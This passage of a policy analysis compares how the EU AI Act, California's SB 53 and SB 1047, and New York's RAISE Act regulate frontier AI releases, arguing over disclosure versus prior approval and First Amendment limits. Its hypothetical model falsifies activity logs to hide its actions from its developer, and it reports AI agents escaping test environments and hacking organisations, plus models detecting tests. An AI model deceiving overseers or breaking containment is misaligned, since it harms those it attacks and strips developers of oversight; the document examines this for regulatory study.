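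Under California law, the falsified activity logs that Alder's engineer discovers on 10 August would not delay the release. The EU code's deadlines for incident reports range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to health or property. Falsified logs that caused no such harm might not trigger any of them. Alder would still have to consider the logs in its risk assessment before 20 August, because a model that hides its actions from its developer is evidence about loss of control, one of the systemic risks the Act covers. If Alder then judged the risk unacceptable, it could not release the model without breaking its commitment.

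But Alder makes this judgment itself. It also chooses the risk tiers and the size of the safety margin, although it has to justify them to the AI Office. If Alder honestly concludes that the risk is acceptable and the office doesn't respond, Alder may release the model that day. Under the silent-regulator test, the commitment resembles a release standard.

Signatories to the code commit not to proceed when the risk doesn't meet their criteria for acceptable risk. They can adjust the criteria, but the commitment is part of the code. This makes it harder to escape than a promise in a framework under SB 53, because the developer can amend that promise or leave it out. A company could abandon the code altogether, but Article 55 would still require it to reduce systemic risks, and it would have to show in another way that it had.

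These rules are weakest on verification. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter objects that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and it asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results. The criticism is fair, because the requirement to stop depends on the developer's honesty and competence. An incautious company is more likely to set lenient criteria and then find that its model meets them.

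### What the Commission can do about a model

*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out the work. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the start date confirmed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted that July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

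The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers only if these are not enough. It can then demand documents and other information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient for judging compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92.

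An evaluation can examine much more than the documents in the Model Report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows requests for source code, model weights and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off logging so that the provider can't see which tests the evaluators run.

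Under Article 93, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article doesn't expressly attach that condition to a withdrawal, though a provider would surely argue that withdrawing a model without an evaluation was disproportionate. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

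A provider risks a fine under Article 101 if it refuses a recall request, breaches the Act, gives false or incomplete information, or denies access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder, with revenue of $2 billion, this comes to $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations. The provider can then see the Commission's file, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read some confidential documents. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. For other measures, Article 94 applies the safeguards of the EU's general law on product surveillance, including a statement of reasons and at least ten working days to respond,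 unless urgency makes this impossible.

### A power to block a release

The Commission could also use the implementing regulation to block a model before release. Under Article 5(3), it may order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and it can act before opening proceedings for a fine. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

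If the AI Office learned about Alder's falsified logs on 13 August and found them alarming enough, the Commission could try to block the 20 August release. None of the three American state laws in the previous section gives an official a comparable power. This is still a stop power rather than an approval requirement, because Alder could release the model if no order came. The Commission would have to notice the problem and act within a week, perhaps before it had received the Model Report.

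The order might also be open to challenge. The Future of Life Institute reads the Act as covering a provider only once it places a model on the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could struggle to identify an infringement by a company that had released nothing there, although it might cite a missed notification under Article 52. A provider could also argue that the Commission exceeded its authority by creating a power to block models in a regulation that the Act authorises for procedural details. The order would be easier to defend if it halted further distribution of a model already on the EU market. No court is known to have ruled on these questions.

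### Enforcement up to December 2026

So far, the Commission has mainly used its power to demand information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The requests went to more than 30 providers, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Some questions concerned safety and security, others copyright and transparency. Most recipients had not been in informal contact with the AI Office.

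On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. In its first requests to providers of the most advanced models, the Commission asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November, according to Uuk, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

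OpenAI and Anthropic came under scrutiny because their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face in OpenAI's case. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these events, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. California's SB 53 had a similar gap. People familiar with the EU cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. That argument would probably be stronger for a model that a company later sold, particularly if its Model Report had left out an escape during testing.

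Bloomberg also reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. There is no public record of a fine, a demand to withdraw a model or an interim order blocking one under these powers.

### Conformity assessment of high-risk systems

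The AI Act requires some AI systems built for particular uses to pass a check before sale, but it does not require this of general-purpose models. The Act classes a system as high-risk if, for example, it ranks job applicants, marks students or identifies people from camera footage. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which tests whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

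In most of the areas on the Act's list, including recruitment and education, the provider carries out this assessment itself and signs a declaration that the system complies. It must do this before selling the product, but it doesn't need anyone else's agreement, so the requirement is not a gate under the silent-regulator test.

Some biometric systems need outside approval. Unless it has fully applied recognised technical standards, a company must obtain a certificate from a notified body before selling software that identifies people from camera footage. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The certificate requirement is a form of prior approval, even though the notified body may be a private company. High-risk AI in products that already need outside certification can face a similar wait.

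None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. While the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

A frontier model can be part of a high-risk system without undergoing its own conformity assessment. If a recruitment firm builds an applicant-ranking tool on Alder's model, the firm will have to assess the tool, and Alder will have to give the firm documentation about the model. Neither company will need a certificate from a notified body.

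## Why lawmakers chose disclosure over approval

Licensing was a mainstream proposal for regulating advanced AI in 2023, but it had disappeared by the time the California and New York legislatures passed their first frontier AI bills. The strictest rule left was a release standard, which would have banned the release of models that were too dangerous, and neither state's governor accepted it.

### OpenAI's licensing proposal

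OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023. According to The Washington Times (2023), he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that he said he would create a new agency that could take away a company's licence. His proposal would have required prior approval for training as well as release.

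Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told senators that mandatory vetting of AI systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to a summary by Tech Policy Press. He has since become more open to government review, at least when it is voluntary. In September 2026 he called the Trump administration's review of a forthcoming OpenAI model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI also opposed California's first frontier AI bill, whose requirements were much lighter than licensing.

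### SB 1047 and its veto

That bill was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send it to the Attorney General.

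Alder, the hypothetical company from the previous sections, could have done all this on 28 February and started training on 1 March. The Attorney General could ask to see the unredacted protocol but could not reject it.

SB 1047 also contained a release standard. A developer could not make a model available "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The same ban applied to any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Alder would therefore have had to assess the model before 1 June, when its engineers started using it for everyday work, rather than before the public release on 20 August.

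The developer had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model. Alder's statement would have been due on 1 July. A company that released its model without using it internally first could have filed the statement 30 days after the public got access, whereas an approval scheme would require the company to file before release.

The bill created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with the power to approve regulations, such as updates to the definition of a covered model, but the board had no role in individual releases. If Alder had reported its falsified activity logs within the bill's 72-hour limit, the Attorney General could have asked a court to block the August release. Without a court order, Alder could have gone ahead at its own legal risk.

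Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities.

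A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. Like SB 1047, it does not distinguish between high-risk and low-risk settings. This suggests that regulating models by size was not his main objection. SB 53 differs more in what it requires of developers, with no release standard, no shutdown requirement and much lower penalties.

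### The rewriting of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill was much shorter than SB 1047 but kept its release standard. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

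Under the bill, a developer would have made the first judgment about whether its model was too risky to release, without needing government approval. The attorney general could have argued in court that the judgment was wrong and asked for an injunction. Some summaries describe a narrower ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), for example, describes it as applying to models that the developer itself had determined to be too risky, but the bill's text contains no such limit.

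In New York, the governor can offer to sign a bill if the legislature agrees to amend it afterwards. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul sent back a draft that replaced the whole text of the RAISE Act with language almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State (2025), which saw the draft. MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill if the legislature refused. The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, won back some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but not the release standard.

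The amendments also changed the definition of "deploy", though this attracted less attention. In the June text, using a model counted as deploying it, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, but in the New York State Legislature's amended text, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party. The legislature also added a finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary because developers' voluntary publications were inconsistent.

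| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval before release | No | No | No | No |
| Release standard | Yes, including internal use | No | Yes, including internal use | No |
| Court orders expressly available | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

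The EU code was weakened less during drafting. Its third draft, published in March 2025, committed signatories to obtaining an independent outside assessment of systemic risk before putting a model on the market, unless the model qualified for an exception. The final version commits them only to outside evaluations of the model, again with exceptions. A slow assessor could delay a release under either version, but neither made release depend on a favourable result or on the AI Office's consent. The code could hardly have added an approval requirement, since its purpose is to explain how to comply with an Act that doesn't contain one.

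This section explains why governors rejected release standards that legislatures had passed, and why the drafters of all these laws left out prior approval from the start.

### Too little evidence to set standards

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to advise the state on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which they produced, makes the most careful case for starting with disclosure. It described methods for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc" and noted that models can often detect when someone is testing them. An agency that must approve or reject models needs a test that separates acceptable ones from unacceptable ones, and if experts don't agree on the test, the agency's decisions will be partly guesswork.

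The group addressed what an international scientific report had called an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for proof, it may arrive too late. The group recommended rules that generate evidence, such as publication requirements, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. Such rules are useful even if lawmakers do not yet know what a safe model looks like.

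SB 53 follows much of this advice, but the group's work doesn't justify stopping at disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues expressly declined to argue for or against any bill. They called for independent verification and wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient", because companies can distort what the public understands even when the evidence is available. Under SB 53, a developer that used no outside evaluators can report that it used none. SB 1047 had included annual audits, which only Illinois later adopted.

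The group also thought that lawmakers did not have to wait for disasters. Its members pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They thought the evidence had strengthened since the veto and cited, among other examples, an OpenAI model that outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

The EU's AI Act fits this explanation less well. For some biometric systems, it requires more outside approval when recognised technical standards are missing. It also lets the Commission withdraw a general-purpose model that is already on sale, which, like approval, requires a judgment about risk. Evidence from actual use may make that judgment easier, but the Commission will still rely on many of the same immature tests.

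A shortage of evidence is therefore a good reason not to write detailed passing criteria into a statute. It is a weaker reason to remove a release standard, because such a standard leaves the details to be worked out case by case. It could even be a reason to let someone other than the developer make the first decision about release.

### No agency able to judge models

An approval requirement would clearly have needed a competent regulator, though few opponents of SB 1047 gave the lack of one as their main reason for opposing the bill. In his 2023 proposal, Altman assumed that Congress would have to create a new agency. Newsom's veto message cited the federal AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, which was still developing guidance on national security risks.

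The choice of state agencies fits this explanation. California sends incident reports to an office that coordinates disaster relief, which would be an odd choice to judge whether a new model can help build a virus. New York's Department of Financial Services has experience licensing banks and insurers, but it has to build its AI office from scratch.

The EU, however, already had a specialist regulator, the AI Office, which can evaluate models itself, and EU law still does not require developers to get its approval. Staffing may be part of the reason. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people, roughly one for each company that received its first information requests, and some of these companies release several models a year. An approval requirement would have created a queue almost immediately.

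But legislatures decide how many people an agency employs. If lawmakers had wanted approval and agencies lacked only the staff, they could have set a later start date, as Illinois did when it delayed its audit requirement until 2028. None of the laws sets a future date for an approval requirement. Lack of capacity explains why approval could not have started in 2025 or 2026, but not why lawmakers made no plans for it.

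### Industry opposition and the threat of a veto

Lobbying is easiest to trace in New York. The American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed more than $250,000 in lobbying contracts there in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads against the act appeared more than 6 million times.

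Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul in the weeks before she sent back her draft. A Tech:NYC representative had said the group wanted the bill to look more like California's law, and Hochul's draft did. Supporters of the bill also held a fundraiser for her, so the donations alone are weak evidence of why she proposed those changes.

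Hochul gave other reasons. She wrote in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit. "Unreasonable risk" is vague, and a developer could not have known how a court would apply it to a model unlike any before it. But this is an argument against a release standard, not against prior approval, under which a company learns before release whether the regulator considers its model acceptable. An agency could also have clarified the standard through regulations, and her own amendments created an office with the power to write them.

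Industry pressure is a convincing explanation for why New York dropped its release standard, given the timing of the changes and the governor's leverage. It probably mattered in California too. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, which it said would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber (2024)).

Pressure on governors can't explain the absence of approval, because the bills never contained it. When Bores introduced the RAISE Act, before the lobbying campaign, he wrote a memo listing four things that AI companies should have to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents (reproduced by MultiState). Approval was not on the list. Sponsors may have left it out because they expected to lose, especially after the fight over SB 1047. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer,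 2025) found that the 2025 state bills had shifted towards transparency partly in response to that controversy. But the parts of SB 1047 it identifies as most contentious were liability, the shutdown requirement, the monitoring of cloud customers and the compute threshold, none of which is an approval requirement.

National governments had influence over the EU's AI Act similar to that of a governor who can veto a bill. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving general-purpose models to codes of conduct. The Act's final rules were stricter than what they proposed. Companies later had influence through the code of practice too, because they could refuse to sign it, as Meta did.

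### Slower innovation and fewer competitors

Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good. This objection is stronger against approval requirements than against the bills he and Hochul received. If a new model brought in a quarter of Alder's $2 billion in annual revenue, a 60-day wait would postpone about $82 million in sales. The most Alder could be fined for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Alder would therefore have reason to fight a waiting period much harder than a disclosure law. Delay also hurts users, who might want the model for medical research or for finding security flaws before criminals do.

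A release standard doesn't set a fixed waiting period, but it can still slow a cautious company, because the company's lawyers may insist on more tests. It can also discourage open release, because a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. SB 1047's supporters would reply that these are the releases that should be slower.

The other economic worry is that only large companies can afford to comply. Bommasani and colleagues warned against burdensome requirements that unfairly favour incumbents. Licensing is especially open to this criticism, because an established company with a compliance department and contacts in government will usually get its licence sooner than a newcomer. Some critics were suspicious of Altman's 2023 proposal for the same reason.

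A state could limit an approval requirement to the large developers that already have the heaviest duties under SB 53. Start-ups could then release models while their largest competitors waited for approval. This would largely answer the complaint that approval requirements entrench large developers, but it would leave a safety gap, since a company with little revenue can still spend heavily on training. The EU's systemic-risk rules have no revenue threshold, so an approval requirement there would have applied to smaller developers too unless lawmakers added an exception.

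The fear of slowing innovation fits all three regimes better than the other explanations. Newsom and the business groups said they feared this, and the EU code allows late Model Reports to help companies get their models to market. Industry pressure led lawmakers to act on that fear in their votes and amendments. Disclosure was then the easiest thing to agree on because evidence was thin and agencies were weak, and a government can require a company to publish a document without knowing how to judge it.

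### The case for approval

The case for requiring approval is stronger than its absence from the laws suggests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) identifies three features of frontier models that make it difficult to rely on penalties after harm has occurred. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it has built. Misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in wide use. Models also spread, because people can steal, copy or publish their weights.

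A law that works mainly through disclosure has several weaknesses. A transparency report can cover only the dangers that the developer has found. If the report is published on the day of release, outside experts can't spot a mistake in time to prevent the first misuse. Once a model's weights are public, no order can retrieve every copy. Penalties are also a poor deterrent when the possible harm is so large. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage is 1,000 times its maximum penalty for a violation.

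Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one of several options, including stronger powers for supervisors. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and could have been excessive for the models of 2023. Much of the disagreement since then has been about whether models have reached that level of risk, rather than whether approval is ever appropriate.

Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful. In "An FDA for AI?", mentioned in the first section, they identified four areas where drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly.

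The product that a regulator would approve is hard to define. A drug company sells the same molecule it tested, but an AI developer can change a model's behaviour after release through fine-tuning, new instructions or access to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes need a new application. SB 53's transparency reports raise a milder version of this problem, and the law leaves developers to decide which changes need a new report.

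The harms are deeply uncertain. A clinical trial with a few thousand patients can measure how often a drug causes liver damage, but there is no equivalent trial for how often a model will help to cause a pandemic. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the model can help a novice with individual steps toward causing one.

A misused AI model can also injure people who have never heard of it, whereas a drug's side effects fall mainly on the people who take it, who have usually consented. A trial on consenting users is therefore less informative for a model than for a drug, although the risk to other people also strengthens the case for protecting them.

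Finally, several companies may share responsibility for one outcome. One trains the model, another fine-tunes it, a third connects it to a bank's computers and a fourth operates the finished system. Approval of the first company's model covers only part of what could go wrong.

These are good reasons not to copy drug regulation. They are less persuasive as reasons to trust developers, who face the same uncertainty and have a financial interest in judging their models safe. They also show that approval could itself do harm. If the public took an official certificate to mean that a model was safe, but the tests behind it were unreliable, people might take fewer precautions. Newsom's phrase "false sense of security" would fit that outcome, though he used it about a bill without certificates.

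Requiring approval before release would also not have covered the most serious incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval before training. That could have applied, but a regulator would have had to judge the models before they existed.

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and several individuals, including Bores, took a position between disclosure and approval in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they warned that transparency "will continue to fall short" unless Congress paired it with binding federal standards. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set the standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, but they didn't ask for licensing by name.

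A government standard would fix a major weakness of SB 53, which lets a company write itself an undemanding framework. But it would not necessarily make developers wait for approval before releasing a model. Congress could require models to meet a security standard and leave enforcement to the courts, so a developer that believed it complied could release whenever it chose. The signatories' demand for more examination of models before deployment suggests an approval requirement, but they did not specify who would decide whether the results were good enough for release. The federal bills of 2026 differ on this question.

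### Whether disclosure leads to gates or replaces them

Supporters of disclosure often present it as a first step. They expect that as companies publish their methods and report incidents, regulators will learn which tests work and how models fail, and lawmakers will eventually know enough to write standards. Carpenter and Ezell also thought that experience with other kinds of AI regulation and better testing could help overcome some of the problems with approval.

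Illinois offers some support for this, since its legislature took a law much like California's and added the annual audit. OpenAI's request in August 2026 for a stronger SB 53 also suggests that building on an existing law can be easier than passing a new one.

But the information that has pushed lawmakers towards stronger rules has mostly come from sources other than developers' required disclosures. The letter to the Senate cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, not anything a developer had disclosed in a transparency report. California's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and New York's will follow a year later. There has been little opportunity to learn from the reports, so it is too early to conclude that they are useless.

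New York's experience supports the opposite theory, that a disclosure law replaces stronger regulation. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. About ten weeks later, Hochul used its text to replace a bill that contained a release standard. An anonymous source quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. California's law gave Hochul a respectable alternative to a veto and let her describe a weaker bill as a step towards national consistency.

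Without SB 53, Hochul might have signed something closer to the original RAISE Act, or she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom did with SB 1047. If she would have vetoed it, the release standard would have been lost anyway, and SB 53 preserved New York's disclosure duties. Federal politics also mattered by then, since President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the bill.

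Bommasani and colleagues found an older precedent in tobacco. After scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, the first US regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required a single line on each packet warning that smoking may be hazardous. Companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and weak federal rules overrode stronger efforts by the states. The companies also kept their own research on the dangers secret. The label was accurate, but it also helped settle the political argument on terms the industry could accept.

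American drug law developed differently. Congress banned false labels in 1906, made companies file safety evidence and wait before selling new drugs in 1938, and required FDA approval in 1962. A poisonous medicine sold in 1937 prompted the second law, and the birth defects that thalidomide caused in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, prompted the third. Both times Congress had earlier rules to strengthen, but the political will to strengthen them came from the disasters.

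In 2009, 43 years after cigarettes first carried warning labels, Congress also required new tobacco products to get the FDA's authorisation before sale.

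## US constitutional and federal limits on state rules

US states face limits on their lawmaking that the EU does not. The First Amendment restricts government control of speech, including laws that compel it, and the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Since December 2025 the federal government has also tried to discourage states from regulating AI. Disclosure duties are constitutionally vulnerable too, but if courts were much more likely to strike down approval requirements, that could help explain why California and New York chose disclosure.

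### Compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish information compels it to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests that courts apply to such laws.

| Test | Where courts apply it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | The law falls |
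| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, going no further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial speech, if the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden | The law survives |

The most lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer. He advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this, because an advertiser has little constitutionally protected interest in withholding accurate facts about his own terms.

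In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test to a California law that required clinics opposed to abortion to tell patients about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The notice did not concern the clinics' own services, and the Court considered abortion a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that a required statement can be accurate and still too controversial for *Zauderer* to apply.

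The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, accepted a similar argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court found that these reports made companies take positions on controversial political subjects, so it applied strict scrutiny and blocked that part of the law. It suggested that a state could require companies only to disclose their existing policies.

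Another 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, is closer to AI safety law. It concerned a California requirement that online services assess the risks their products posed to children and plan how to reduce them. Companies had to give these assessments to the Attorney General on request but did not have to publish them. The court still applied strict scrutiny, because the law made businesses "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content.

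Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, challenged SB 53's transparency report requirement. A court would probably let California require the release date, the supported languages and the extent of outside testing, because these are facts about Alder's own product. The summary of Alder's catastrophic risk assessment is more open to challenge, because Alder could argue that California has made it give an opinion on a disputed question, using the state's definition of catastrophe. The Ninth Circuit has struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, and scientists also disagree about how likely AI is to cause mass casualties.

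California would have good replies. SB 53 requires Alder to summarise its own assessment but does not prescribe a conclusion, so Alder could truthfully report that it found no serious risk. The glyphosate warning made sellers deliver the state's message. The reports at issue in *NetChoice* also pressured companies to suppress other people's speech, whereas a report on whether a model can help someone make a virus concerns a hazard of the company's own product. These differences should save the risk summary, but the Ninth Circuit's recent decisions make that far from certain.

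An approval requirement is less vulnerable to challenge under this doctrine than a disclosure duty. Drug companies file thousands of pages to get a medicine approved, and courts generally treat those filings as part of regulating the medicine.

### xAI's suit against the training-data law

The first major test of an AI disclosure law concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data before making a generative AI system available to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

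xAI argues that California's training-data disclosure law compels it to speak, is too vague, and takes its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports xAI's claim that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The trade-secret argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which allows redactions.

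On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. He suggested that they might be factual and uncontroversial, but declined to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has used it only against misleading advertising. He applied *Central Hudson* instead and found it too early to tell whether California had demanded more than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold note his warning that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

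The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force while the district court waits. The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning could bind federal trial judges throughout the circuit.

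Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, told Transformer that the chance of this was "probably pretty low". The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, also supports California. In its brief, summarised in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

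SB 53 is the most vulnerable. AB 2013 mostly requires factual disclosures, so if it failed strict scrutiny, SB 53, which also requires risk assessments, would be at serious risk of failing too. New York's law is safer because Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind courts there. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has applied *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertising since 2001, when it upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on light bulbs that contain mercury.

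### Permission to publish a model

Approval requirements raise a different First Amendment issue, the rule against prior restraints. Courts are more suspicious of a law that makes people get permission before speaking than of one that punishes them afterwards. If publishing a model counts as speech, requiring a permit to release it would be a prior restraint.

The main precedent for treating software this way is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley in the 1990s, wrote an encryption program and wanted to post its source code online. Export rules treated posting it as sending a weapon-like technology abroad and required a licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. It reasoned that cryptographers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate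 deadlines or court review.

*Bernstein* is well known, but it offers limited support for treating model weights as protected speech. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so the opinion is not binding precedent. The panel also limited its reasoning to source code that people can read. People don't read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads code, although researchers do study weights and share them for that purpose.

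If a court treated a release permit as a licence to speak, the permit would probably need the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censorship board must either license a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. In court, the board must prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must decide promptly.

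These safeguards in effect set a constitutional rule for what happens when an agency doesn't respond. Under *Freedman*, a board cannot block a film by doing nothing, so a law like the Permission Act in the first section, which makes a developer wait as long as the agency takes, would fail. A notify-and-wait rule has a better chance if the wait is short. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld a law on seizing obscene imports only by reading it to require customs officials to start court proceedings within 14 days and finish them within 60 more. Giving an AI agency 60 days just to read a report might be too long.

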